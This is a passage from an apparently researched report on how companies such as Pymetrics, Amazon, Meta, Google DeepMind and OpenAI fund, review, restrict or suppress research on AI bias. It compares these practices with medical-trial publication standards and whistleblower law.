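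Advance notice can shorten this delay. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results of *Gender Shades* to the companies they had tested before releasing them. The companies could point out errors or start work on a fix, but they had no control over the text. Computer security researchers similarly tell a software maker about a flaw privately and give it time to respond before they publish. Gebru had given her managers at Microsoft little advance notice that the study covered one of the company's products. A product manager questioned her about it, and the laboratory then promoted press coverage of the results on its home page.

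A company that gets advance notice of the findings could threaten to sue the researchers, or quietly change its product so that the figures are out of date when they are published. Researchers can limit these risks by recording the date and version they tested, setting a fixed period for comments and asking for the comments in writing. If they print the company's reply beside their results, readers get the context and know who supplied it.

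Amazon's response to a later audit shows how such an argument can take place in public. In *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and found that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had all reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon's Rekognition, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

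Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud computing business, publicly disputed the results after the study came out. He pointed out that the researchers had tested face analysis, whereas police forces use face recognition to look for a particular person. He also objected to how they handled the confidence score that Rekognition attaches to each answer. Customers can ignore answers that score below a threshold they choose, and Amazon recommended 99% for police work.

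Both statements were accurate, but they did not refute the audit. Raji and Buolamwini had measured how often the software got a person's gender wrong. The difference between the two tasks limits only what their figures can prove about police searches. The threshold matters if customers use it. In April 2019, more than two dozen AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, answered Wood in an open letter. They argued that bias in one kind of face software is a reason to worry about the other, and that no law required the police to follow Amazon's advice.

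## What control may a company have over university research it funds?

Raji and Buolamwini did not need Amazon's permission to publish their audit, so the company could only dispute it afterwards. Other university researchers who take a company's money or depend on its data have academic freedom in principle, but the company's say over a paper depends on the type of funding and the contract their university signed.

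### Gifts, grants and contracts

A gift is a donation, often for a named researcher or a broad subject. The university promises no particular results, and the donor normally has no right to see a paper before it is published. A grant pays for a project that a researcher described in an application, and the funder usually expects progress reports. A sponsored research agreement is a contract that defines the research, the price, the deadline, who owns any inventions and what rights the company has before publication.

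People use "grant" and "sponsored research" loosely. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe Pymetrics's payment for the audit of its hiring software as a grant to their university, but the two parties had signed a sponsored research agreement. Readers have to check the terms of an agreement to find out what it allows the company to do.

### What a publication clause can allow

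The publication clause of a contract can give the company anything from a courtesy copy to a veto. The usual possibilities, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. An advance copy. The company learns what is coming and can prepare a response.
2. A fixed comment period. The company can suggest changes, but the authors may submit the paper once the period ends.
3. A delay for patents. In many countries an inventor who publishes first can lose the right to a patent, so the university waits while lawyers file an application.
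4. Removal of confidential information, such as source code or customers' data.
5. Approval. The authors cannot publish until the company agrees.

The current standard contract of Northeastern University (2026), a private university in Boston, allows versions of the first four and forbids the fifth. The company gets a copy at least 30 days before the authors submit a paper, or five days before they submit an abstract. It may check for patentable inventions and for accidental disclosure of its proprietary information. The university will remove that information on request, and will delay publication by up to 30 more days if the company wants a patent. Otherwise, "Sponsor may not edit the materials or limit dissemination of the research results". If the company doesn't respond in time, the university may publish.

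The company can therefore delay submission by about 60 days at most. Google's official rule gave its reviewers two weeks to read an employee's paper. A company may get longer to review a university's paper, but it has much less control over that paper.

A right to remove confidential information could become a veto if the company could call the results confidential. Northeastern University prevents this by not counting data developed during the project as the company's proprietary information. A company could ask the university to delete a line of the company's source code, but not the error rates researchers calculated by running the code.

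The American Association of University Professors takes a similar position in the 56 principles on ties with industry that it published in 2014. It accepts short delays for patents and for removing confidential information. It wants universities to prohibit sponsors from making academics revise, withhold or delete anything else. Sponsors may suggest changes, but researchers must be free to reject them. These are recommendations, so a university that wants a company's money can agree to weaker terms.

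### The Pymetrics contract

Christo Wilson, who led the audit of Pymetrics, posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report on his *Algorithm Audits* page. Readers can therefore compare what the company paid for with what the researchers published, which is rarely possible.

Pymetrics agreed to pay $104,465 for about four months' work in 2020. The last instalment was due within 30 days of the end of the project and the final report within 60, so the university could collect all the money before it delivered the findings, and Wilson and colleagues say it did. Either side could end the contract, but only with 90 days' notice, which made cancellation a weak threat in such a short project.

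The contract contained the same basic publication clause as the current standard version, including its time limits and ban on editing. It also gave Northeastern University "full and final editorial control over the content of all reports". But if the researchers had negative findings, an extra provision allowed Pymetrics to start fixing the problems and have its efforts documented in the publication.

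This was a request to add context, agreed before anyone knew the results, and readers can look up the clause. But it applied only to negative findings, and the university had apparently given up the right to refuse the addition. It is unclear how this fits with the university's final editorial control. The software passed the audit, so the two sides may never have had to resolve this. The current standard contract has no such provision.

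Pymetrics also got permission to use the university's name and logo in a first press release about the project. Under the current standard contract, a company needs written approval for any advertising that mentions the university. Part of an audit's value to a company is publicity, so this permission may have mattered to Pymetrics as much as anything in the publication clause.

The limits on the questions were more important than the limits on publication. Before they started, Wilson and colleagues agreed not to question the company's use of the four-fifths rule or its choice of demographic groups. They also agreed not to test combinations of groups, such as black women. An invented example shows what this could hide. Suppose that 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job and pass the screening at these rates:

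| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| White applicants | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| All | 55% | 45% | 50% |

The pass rate for women is about 82% of the rate for men (45 ÷ 55), and the rate for black applicants is also about 82% of the rate for white applicants. Both are above the required 80%, but black women pass only half as often as black men or white women. *Gender Shades* found its largest errors in a combined group like this, and Buolamwini and Gebru could not have reported them under the Pymetrics terms.

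Wilson and colleagues write that Pymetrics had expressed an interest in studying combined groups but saw a legal risk. US regulators did not recognise these groups in this context, so someone might sue if the company chose a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulators had not set. This is a plausible reason for not changing the product, but a weaker one for not measuring the gap, because the researchers could have reported the figures and left the company to decide what to do about them.

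Within the agreed scope, the audit seems to have been serious. The researchers read the source code and tried to trick the system into approving a biased model, but Pymetrics's tests caught every attempt. The researchers say they kept their methods secret, although the work plan attached to the contract had already mentioned that they might feed the system data from, for example, only white men. They also published a weakness, which was that nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing a model without checking it for bias. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second employee's review.

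The contract made it hard for anyone to repeat the work. It required the team to delete the company's data within 24 hours of the project's end and barred them from using it for anything else, even continuing the audit. Wilson also had to promise not to take a job with a competitor.

Young and colleagues complained that peer reviewers probably did not know who had paid for the audit. The published paper twice calls Northeastern "Major University", apparently a placeholder left over from the anonymous version. One instance is in the passage about payment, so the reviewers may have seen it. If they did, they could have known that Pymetrics had paid, though not necessarily that its chief executive was an author.

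*Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a paper from the Washington research institute Brookings, examines early public audits of hiring software and concludes that auditing alone will not produce accountability. It calls for specific standards and regulatory oversight. Fixed standards would help with the problem in the Pymetrics contract, because the company would no longer negotiate which groups the auditors could compare.

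### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019 Amazon agreed to fund research on fairness in AI together with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that pays for much of the country's university science. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) puts the programme's value at $20 million. Amazon was also in a public argument that spring about bias in Rekognition. AIwire (2019) reported that sceptics feared Amazon and other companies would have too much influence over standards for fair AI.

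The programme gave Amazon no role in choosing projects. In its 2021 call for proposals, which offered 10 to 12 awards of $600,000 to $1 million, NSF said that Amazon would neither take part in the peer review nor observe it. The company would not see the proposals, only summary figures such as how many had arrived and how the reviewers had rated them. Amazon staff could advise a project if the researchers asked, but the researchers did not have to follow the advice.

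The call gave Amazon no right to read papers before publication. Researchers had to publish all their results promptly, although they could hold back data and software describing an invention while they applied for a patent. Amazon could ask for reports, meetings and site visits, but NSF told researchers not to give the company anything not public. Pymetrics, by contrast, could read a paper a month before submission.

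Amazon did get some commercial benefits. The researchers had to give it a free licence to any inventions. They also had to release their code under terms that let a company build it into a closed product. NSF ruled out the best-known licences that require a company to share its changes to the code.

Amazon could also have influenced the subject matter, since it helped to define the programme. According to the call, the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", and every team had to have a lead researcher with computer science expertise and show "computational innovation". These terms would suit a project to build a fairer face-recognition system better than a study of whether the police should use such a system at all. But the call also invited work on the theoretical limits of fairness and on detecting bias in systems already in use, so unwelcome results were still possible.

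Amazon paid its share of each award through a separate "contract or gift" and managed that agreement at its own discretion. NSF did not print those agreements in its call, so they may contain further terms that outsiders cannot check. NSF's public award figures also leave out Amazon's share, though researchers had to acknowledge both funders in their papers. Amazon Science, the company's research site, announced 13 projects from the last round, and NSF has since archived the programme.

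### The 2020 election studies with Meta

The largest of the three collaborations had the strictest rules about money. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to let academics study how its platforms affected the US election. The project studied political attitudes, not racial or gender bias, but the researchers needed access to the software that chooses what each user sees. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, picked 15 others to join them. Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the outside researchers or restrict their questions or conclusions. It also promised that they would publish in free-to-read journals.

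The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He watched about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts, emails and peer reviews. He described his observations to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

Wagner thought the studies were rigorous and trustworthy. The outside academics controlled the design, the analysis and the wording, and an outsider was always the lead author. When Meta wanted to release its own statement about the first results before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected and the company waited. But he concluded that the project was not a model for others, because the researchers had "independence by permission". He gave several reasons:

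- Meta paid for the study, even though it did not pay the academics.
- The academics could inspect the code and watch Meta's staff run analyses, but they never had the raw data about individual users on their own computers.
- Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also rejected proposals to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation, which is hard to reconcile with its promise not to restrict questions.
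- Meta's researchers recommended finishing some papers first. These were the experiments they expected to show the smallest effects.

Wagner was careful about the last point because the experiments were also the easiest to analyse and the most likely to interest a leading journal. Meta's advice may have been sensible as well as convenient for the company. In another episode, one team asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that it couldn't have them. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

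The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the algorithm. Changes like this affected what people saw but had little measurable effect on their political attitudes over three months. Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, said the papers added to research showing little sign that the platforms alone caused harmful polarisation. Some of the academics disagreed, and Wagner said Clegg's reading went beyond what the papers showed. No publication clause would have prevented the dispute, since a sponsor can leave a paper unchanged and still describe it misleadingly.

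*Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) recounts the more damaging later discovery that Facebook had significantly changed its algorithm during the study period, possibly reducing the amount of polarising content. The researchers, who had full control over their conclusions but not over the product they were studying, acknowledged that this could have affected their results.

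Companies can also give researchers wrong data by accident. In an earlier project, Facebook gave at least 110 researchers a data set that omitted US users with no detectable political affiliation, almost half of its US users, according to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*. The researchers had to re-examine their work when the corrected data arrived. Outsiders would struggle to catch such a mistake if they had no other source to check against.

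### Influence without a contract

A donor with no rights over a paper may still influence it if the researcher hopes for another donation. In 2021, Luke Stark turned down $60,000 from Google in protest at its treatment of Gebru and Mitchell. This protected his independence and drew some attention to the dispute, but it hurt him far more than it hurt Google, which could give the money to someone less critical.

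Kirkham (2022) argues in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* that this kind of dependence is a problem for the whole field. Companies fund research, hire PhD students, control valuable data and supply many of the people who run conferences. Academics therefore risk losing several kinds of support at once if they offend a large company, and may keep quiet without being threatened. Universities make this worse when they judge staff by how much grant money they bring in.

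Abdalla and Abdalla offer some evidence of how common such ties are. Among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, they found 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish. Of these, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. If none of the 16 other ethics researchers, whose funding they could not establish, had received any, the share would be 39%. The figure for all computer science professors with known funding was 52%, so the ethics researchers were not much more likely to have had such funding. These figures don't measure whether the funding changed what the professors wrote.

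Kirkham wants universities to stop counting company money as a sign of good performance, and he wants companies to fund institutions instead of named individuals. He also wants conferences to reject a paper if other qualified researchers cannot get fair access to the same data. That last proposal conflicts with the main argument for collaboration, that companies hold data nobody can get any other way. Kirkham concedes that some studies are possible only with a company's help. A strict version of his rule would probably have kept both the Pymetrics audit and the Meta studies from being published.

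The argument for collaboration is strong when researchers need something only the company can provide. Only Meta could change the feeds of thousands of its users for an experiment, and only Pymetrics could show its source code to an auditor. But researchers gain little by accepting a company's conditions if they can answer a question from outside. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the public versions of three products and their own set of photographs, and Wilson's group has also audited companies without their knowledge or permission.

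### What medicine learned about sponsors

Drug companies have paid universities to test their products for decades, and medical journals dealt with the conflict of interest long before AI conferences did. In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would not publish studies if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The committee now advises authors to avoid contracts that limit their access to the data or their freedom to publish, and requires them to disclose the sponsor's role. Under the 2001 rule, an editor might well have rejected the Meta studies, because only Meta held the raw data.

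In *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005), Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert surveyed the administrators who negotiated clinical-trial contracts with companies at US medical schools, and 107 of 122 replied. More than 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it. They were more divided on whether a sponsor could write the first draft, which half would allow and 40% would not. A quarter would let the sponsor insert its own statistical analysis.

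In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols limited the researchers' right to publish. Under 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the paper, or both. None of the articles published about the trials mentioned these limits.

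The two results are not directly comparable. The Danish trials were about a decade older and came before the editors' announcement, so practice may have improved since. But Mello and her co-authors asked administrators what they would accept, and people may describe their standards more favourably than their signed contracts justify. The Danish study is better evidence of what companies actually obtained, at least in one city at one time.

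### Which protections would work for AI audits?

The ban on vetoes would be easy to apply to AI research, since Northeastern University's standard contract already includes one. Disclosure would also be easy to apply. FAccT copied it from medicine in 2023, though it later relaxed the requirement. Conferences could also ask researchers to publish the contract for any company-funded audit, as Wilson did. A company might want to redact a price or a technical detail, but it would have little reason to hide the publication clause unless its terms were bad.

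Medical journals also require researchers to register a trial publicly before they enrol the first patient, so that a trial with disappointing results can't go unnoticed. The same rule would suit audits that companies commission. If the Pymetrics software had failed and nobody had submitted a paper, outsiders could have learned from a register that the audit had taken place and asked for the results. Public registration would work badly for audits done without the company's knowledge, because the company could change its product before the test. Researchers doing these audits could instead file a sealed plan and open it when they publish.

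The medical rule about access to data is harder to apply to AI research. A medical researcher can normally hold a copy of the trial data, whereas Wilson's team had to work inside a virtual machine that Pymetrics provided, under a contract that required the data to be deleted. Meta cited its users' privacy as a reason to restrict access. As a compromise, universities could ask for contracts that let the company keep the data secure but require it to preserve them for several years, so that a second team can check the results under the same conditions.

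AI research most lacks the protection of independent replication. Heiss and Freiling point out that researchers can't examine a platform's algorithm without the company's help, as they can a drug or a food. A drug also stays the same from one study to the next, while a company can change its software overnight. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence on a drug before anyone may sell it, but social media platforms have no equivalent regulator.

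Heiss and Freiling suggest that independent agencies collect money from companies and decide which projects to fund. This would be stronger than the arrangement between Amazon and NSF, because the company would not have its own agreement with each researcher. The agencies would not provide access to data, so Heiss and Freiling rely on the law for that. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to open internal data to approved researchers who study risks to society. Early reports found that many platforms read the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without a clear explanation. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025), in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, expect this to continue, because platforms have strong incentives to comply only in part. The law also does not help with most audits like the Pymetrics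 one, since a company that sells screening software to employers is not a very large online platform.

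## How do Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide what is published?

Employees have much less room to bargain over publication terms than a university does before it accepts a company's money. Scientists in the technology industry generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders learn how the approval process works mainly from leaked messages, testimony and former employees, who often left unhappily. They seldom hear about papers that were approved without trouble.

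### Three reasons to hold research back

Company review can protect trade secrets, limit legal exposure or protect the company's reputation. A company can use one approval form for all three purposes, and an author can't tell from a refusal which one was the reason. But the company should ask for different things depending on which concern it has.

Trade secrets lose value as competitors catch up, so a company that wants to protect them will ask for a delay or for fewer technical details. Protecting trade secrets gives it no reason to object to a paper's pessimistic tone.

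A company's legal exposure depends on what it knew and wrote down. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents, including unpublished research. A cautious lawyer may therefore try to stop researchers from collecting data on bias at all.

A company worried about its reputation will pay attention to a paper's adjectives, product names and timing, because outsiders will read the paper. It may not mind if the same finding circulates in an internal memo.

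These signs are useful but not conclusive. A single table of error rates by race could hint at what was in the training data, support a discrimination claim and lead to bad press. A company can also give only its most respectable reason in public.

### Microsoft and *Gender Shades*

Microsoft had reason to worry about its reputation in February 2018, when a paper co-written by one of its own researchers exposed the failures of its face-analysis service. The company seems to have done very little about the paper. Simonite writes that Microsoft kept its research division relatively isolated from the rest of the business to give researchers freedom. He mentions that one product manager asked questions, but he mentions no request for changes. The laboratory then put a *New York Times* article about the paper on its home page, with the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, If You're a White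 Guy" and a photograph of Gebru.

Microsoft also let Gebru build on the study's criticism afterwards, in her main project there. She and her collaborators proposed "datasheets" in which engineers would record what a data set contains, and they cited *Gender Shades* as evidence that carelessness about data can make software biased.

Gender Shades is only one case, though, and an unusual one. Gebru and Buolamwini had tested Microsoft's service before Gebru joined the company in the summer of 2017, so Microsoft could not have stopped the measurements. Buolamwini, at MIT, could have published them without her. Microsoft also did not depend on guessing the gender of faces the way Google depends on search. The case shows that a company can leave such a paper alone without obvious serious harm to itself, but it does not show how Microsoft would treat an audit of a more valuable product today.

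### Twitter's audits of itself

Twitter went further than Microsoft, because its own staff did the testing and the company announced the results. In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's software for cropping photo previews often seemed to keep white faces and cut out black ones. Twitter's researchers tested the software and published a paper in May 2021. In choosing between two faces, the software departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. Twitter largely stopped using automatic cropping in its mobile app and released the researchers' code so that others could repeat the test.

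That October Twitter published a study of how much the algorithm behind its main feed increased the reach of each party's politicians. The researchers compared users whose feed the algorithm arranged with a random group, nearly two million accounts, that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Twitter said it did not know why. At Google, the same study would have needed consultation because it covered at least two of the sensitive topics, recommendation and political affiliation.

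Publication may have harmed Twitter less than it seems. Users had already posted their own tests of the cropping, so the problem was public, and the company could announce a remedy along with the finding. The political study was awkward, but it also gave Twitter an answer to American conservatives who accused it of suppressing them. Even so, Twitter published an unflattering finding about the feed its business depended on, without being able to explain it. The policy ended after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and, within weeks, dismissed most of the team responsible for this kind of work.

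### The Instagram study that Facebook stopped

By contrast, managers at Facebook, now Meta, told researchers to stop studying racial bias in Instagram's system for automatically disabling accounts and not to share their findings with colleagues, according to employees who spoke to NBC News in July 2020 (The Hill, *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*). The researchers had studied the software, which disables accounts for bullying and other offences, in mid-2019. They found that it was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were black than of users who seemed to be white.

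The 50% figure is relative. If the software disabled 2 in every 1,000 accounts that seemed to belong to white users, it would disable 3 in every 1,000 that seemed to belong to black users. Neither The Hill nor Gizmodo reported the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many people the gap affected.

The two outlets also disagree about whether Facebook launched the system that the researchers had tested. The Hill wrote that Facebook introduced it despite the warning. Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram’s Racist Algorithm* says that the researchers had tested proposed rules that Facebook never launched, and that Instagram adopted a revised version. This suggests that the company may have acted on the finding, but employees said that Facebook did not let them test the revised version for racial bias.

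NBC News also obtained an internal chart from July 2019 about hate speech. Facebook's policy treated an insult to white people the same as an identical insult to black people. Its software removed proportionally more attacks on white people than users reported, and proportionally fewer on black, Jewish and transgender people. One employee concluded that the tools "disproportionately defend white men". The mismatch was a good reason to investigate further, although user reports are an imperfect standard because some groups may report insults more readily than others.

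Facebook called the researchers' original method flawed. Alex Schultz, its vice-president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had ignored research and told The Hill that it had set additional standards so that staff would study bias in a "rigorous and ethical way". Gizmodo reported that the company did not deny halting the work and was looking for better ways to test for racial bias.

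The criticism of the method is plausible. The researchers did not know users' race and had to infer it from behaviour. If they identified black users partly by the subjects those users discussed, a higher removal rate might reflect how the software treated those subjects, whoever wrote about them. That would still be worth knowing. Researchers usually respond to a flawed method by improving it and running the test again, which the halt prevented for a time.

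The order not to tell colleagues seems more likely to have been about legal exposure or reputation than trade secrets, since colleagues were also bound by confidentiality. There is no report that the researchers were planning a paper, and Facebook stopped the work before anyone had a manuscript to review. Google's rule on consulting lawyers at the start of a project could also stop work that early.

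### Lawyers in Meta's research on sensitive subjects

The other recent cases concern child safety, commercial competition and jobs. They show how companies now control research, but none is evidence that a company suppressed a paper on fairness.

In May 2025 six current and former Meta researchers gave the US Congress documents about the company's products, above all its virtual-reality headsets. Two of the six testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Jason Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, said that Meta had tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen, another former employee, revealed internal findings about teenagers' mental health in 2021. In areas such as safety and young users, each researcher had to show plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer for approval at every stage. He also said that Meta:

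- decided which topics, questions and methods researchers could use, and halted studies it considered too risky
- had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them
- softened or deleted findings in finished reports
- had recordings and notes destroyed

One of Sattizahn's examples is close to bias research, though it concerns how users treated one another rather than whether software treated them unequally. In a survey of people who used Meta's headsets, 26% of the women and 14% of the men said they had experienced sexism, and 17% of all users reported racism. Sattizahn says Meta told him to describe such harm as a problem of the whole industry and not of its own product, and later removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it did not want the answers. Google's reviewers similarly had references to Google products removed from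 the recommender paper, but Meta's change went deeper because it prevented researchers from collecting the data.

Cayce Savage led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) describes a "legal counterpart" who decided what she could study and checked that her reports would not create a risk for Meta if they became public. The scrutiny grew so much that she doubted she could have issued her early 2022 reports a year later. She wanted to measure how many children in virtual reality experienced harms such as sexual solicitation, but Meta did not allow it.

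Legal exposure explains much of this. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts what companies may collect about children under 13. Savage said that if Meta acknowledged its under-age users, it would have to remove them, which would also reduce the user numbers it reports to shareholders. A letter from lawyers for two of the other whistleblowers quotes a 2023 message in which a Meta lawyer advised a researcher, "due to regulatory concerns", to avoid data showing that children used the headsets. US Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) attached that letter to one he sent to Meta.

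Meta responded to the allegations by saying that any deletions would have been made to protect the privacy of minors, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report. This may well be true of some recordings, because a company that finds it has recorded a child without a parent's consent may have to erase the recording. That reason would not explain why Meta would remove questions about distress from a survey, or ask a researcher to blame the industry for what Meta's own users had reported.

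Meta had reason to fear lawsuits. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and awarded the state $375 million. Sattizahn testified in the case. The jury did not decide whether Meta had manipulated its research, but the verdict shows how much such evidence can cost a company and why lawyers might prefer that nobody gather it.

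### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind's reported reasons were more commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research. Its rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and approval from several people, according to the Investing.com summary *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The scientists said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their account agrees with Carlini's complaint from the previous month, although he may have been one of the anonymous sources.

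A company that pays for an invention can reasonably keep it from competitors for half a year. Critics worry more about the loss to science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose company Iris.ai makes software for researchers, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold as readily. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and more than two million researchers have used its second version.

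Protecting inventions does not explain every case in the report. Researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's own models, such as Gemini, performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A poor test result reveals little that a rival could use, so the likelier motive is protecting Google's reputation. DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that research would presumably have hurt OpenAI more than Google. Managers may have wanted to avoid a public exchange of criticism, but this is a guess.

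Delaying publication can protect a company's reputation as well as its secrets. Companies replace AI models quickly, so by the time a critical test is published, customers may no longer use the product it describes. If Microsoft's own staff had done the *Gender Shades* audit under a six-month embargo, the company could have replaced the software before publication and dismissed the results as out of date. There is no report that DeepMind has applied its embargo to a bias audit.

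### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four people familiar with the matter said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. He wrote in a parting message of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

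OpenAI answered that it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that he was not against talking about hard subjects. But he wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution", since it also released the technology its researchers studied, and that people expected it to "build the solutions" as well as point out problems.

Kwon's argument resembles Jeff Dean's complaint that Gebru's paper ignored efforts to reduce the harms it described. It is a good reason to do more research on solutions, but a much weaker reason to delay publishing a problem until there is a solution, because workers and governments may want to prepare for job losses whether or not OpenAI has a remedy. It is unclear from the public part of the memo whether researchers could still publish a paper on harm alone. No blocked paper or edited draft has become public,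 so the allegation rests on what four unnamed people said about the general direction.

Other facts are consistent with the accusation that OpenAI censors its own research, but don't prove it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* noted that the team recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that the limits on publishing had "become too much". He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. Such limits could arise without any plan to hide bad news, if each reviewer has one objection and nobody is responsible for getting the paper published.

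The team's place in the company gives some reason to suspect that concern for reputation influences what it publishes. Its head, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former political adviser known for managing crises. Google is similarly moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. A global affairs department deals with governments and public policy, so its managers have to consider the political effect of what their staff write. They may still approve critical papers, but the Microsoft laboratory that did not interfere with *Gender Shades* was separate from the business.

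### Criticism after leaving

Researchers who lose an argument over a paper can resign and describe what happened, unless their contract forbids it. A confidentiality clause covers secret information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if the critic uses only public facts. Confidentiality clauses already protect trade secrets, so the main purpose of a non-disparagement clause must be to protect the company's reputation.

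On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that staff at Google DeepMind in Britain were protesting against a lifelong clause of this kind. The newspaper had examined a contract and interviewed two employees. The protest grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left in October, decided to ignore the clause and speak to the press. Other employees then checked their contracts and found similar wording, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

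Liguori objected to Google's military work and its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and had no dispute over a research paper. But a ban on criticism would also apply to a scientist who wanted to complain about edits to a bias study. Liguori told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different".

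Google made some concessions. An executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, and Google removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts. A spokesperson said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google did not change existing contracts, though employees want it to.

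They have a point, because a later executive could withdraw an informal assurance more easily than a change to the contract, and the assurance applies only to people who have left. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who thought that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may have copied the wording from older contracts without intending to intimidate anyone, but a cautious employee would keep quiet either way.

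### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws can override a contract, but they mainly protect people who report illegal or dangerous conduct. A company normally breaks no law by refusing to publish a paper, so legal protection for a researcher with a suppressed finding on bias depends mostly on whether the finding itself shows such conduct.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. Workers keep this protection after they leave, and a contract term is void if it would prevent a protected disclosure. This limits how Google could use its lifetime clause but, as Radar Digital warns,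 the law does not protect all public criticism.

Bias can come under the British law because the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination by employers and by businesses that serve the public. Suppose a company's researchers found that its hiring software rejected far more black applicants than equally qualified white ones, and managers suppressed the result. The researchers could reasonably argue that they had evidence of a legal breach and an attempt to conceal it. They would have a weaker case if they had found only that a product misidentified gender more often in some groups than in others, since unequal error rates are not always unlawful. A scientist would probably have no case if a lawyer had only changed "dangers" to "risks" in a paper.

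British law makes it fairly easy for a researcher to report a concern to their employer or the appropriate regulator. A researcher who goes to a newspaper has to meet further conditions, such as having raised the matter internally first or having good reason to expect reprisals or the destruction of evidence.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, similarly protects employees who reasonably believe something violates the law and report it to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Discriminatory hiring software could qualify. The section does not list journalists or conference organisers among the people an employee may tell.

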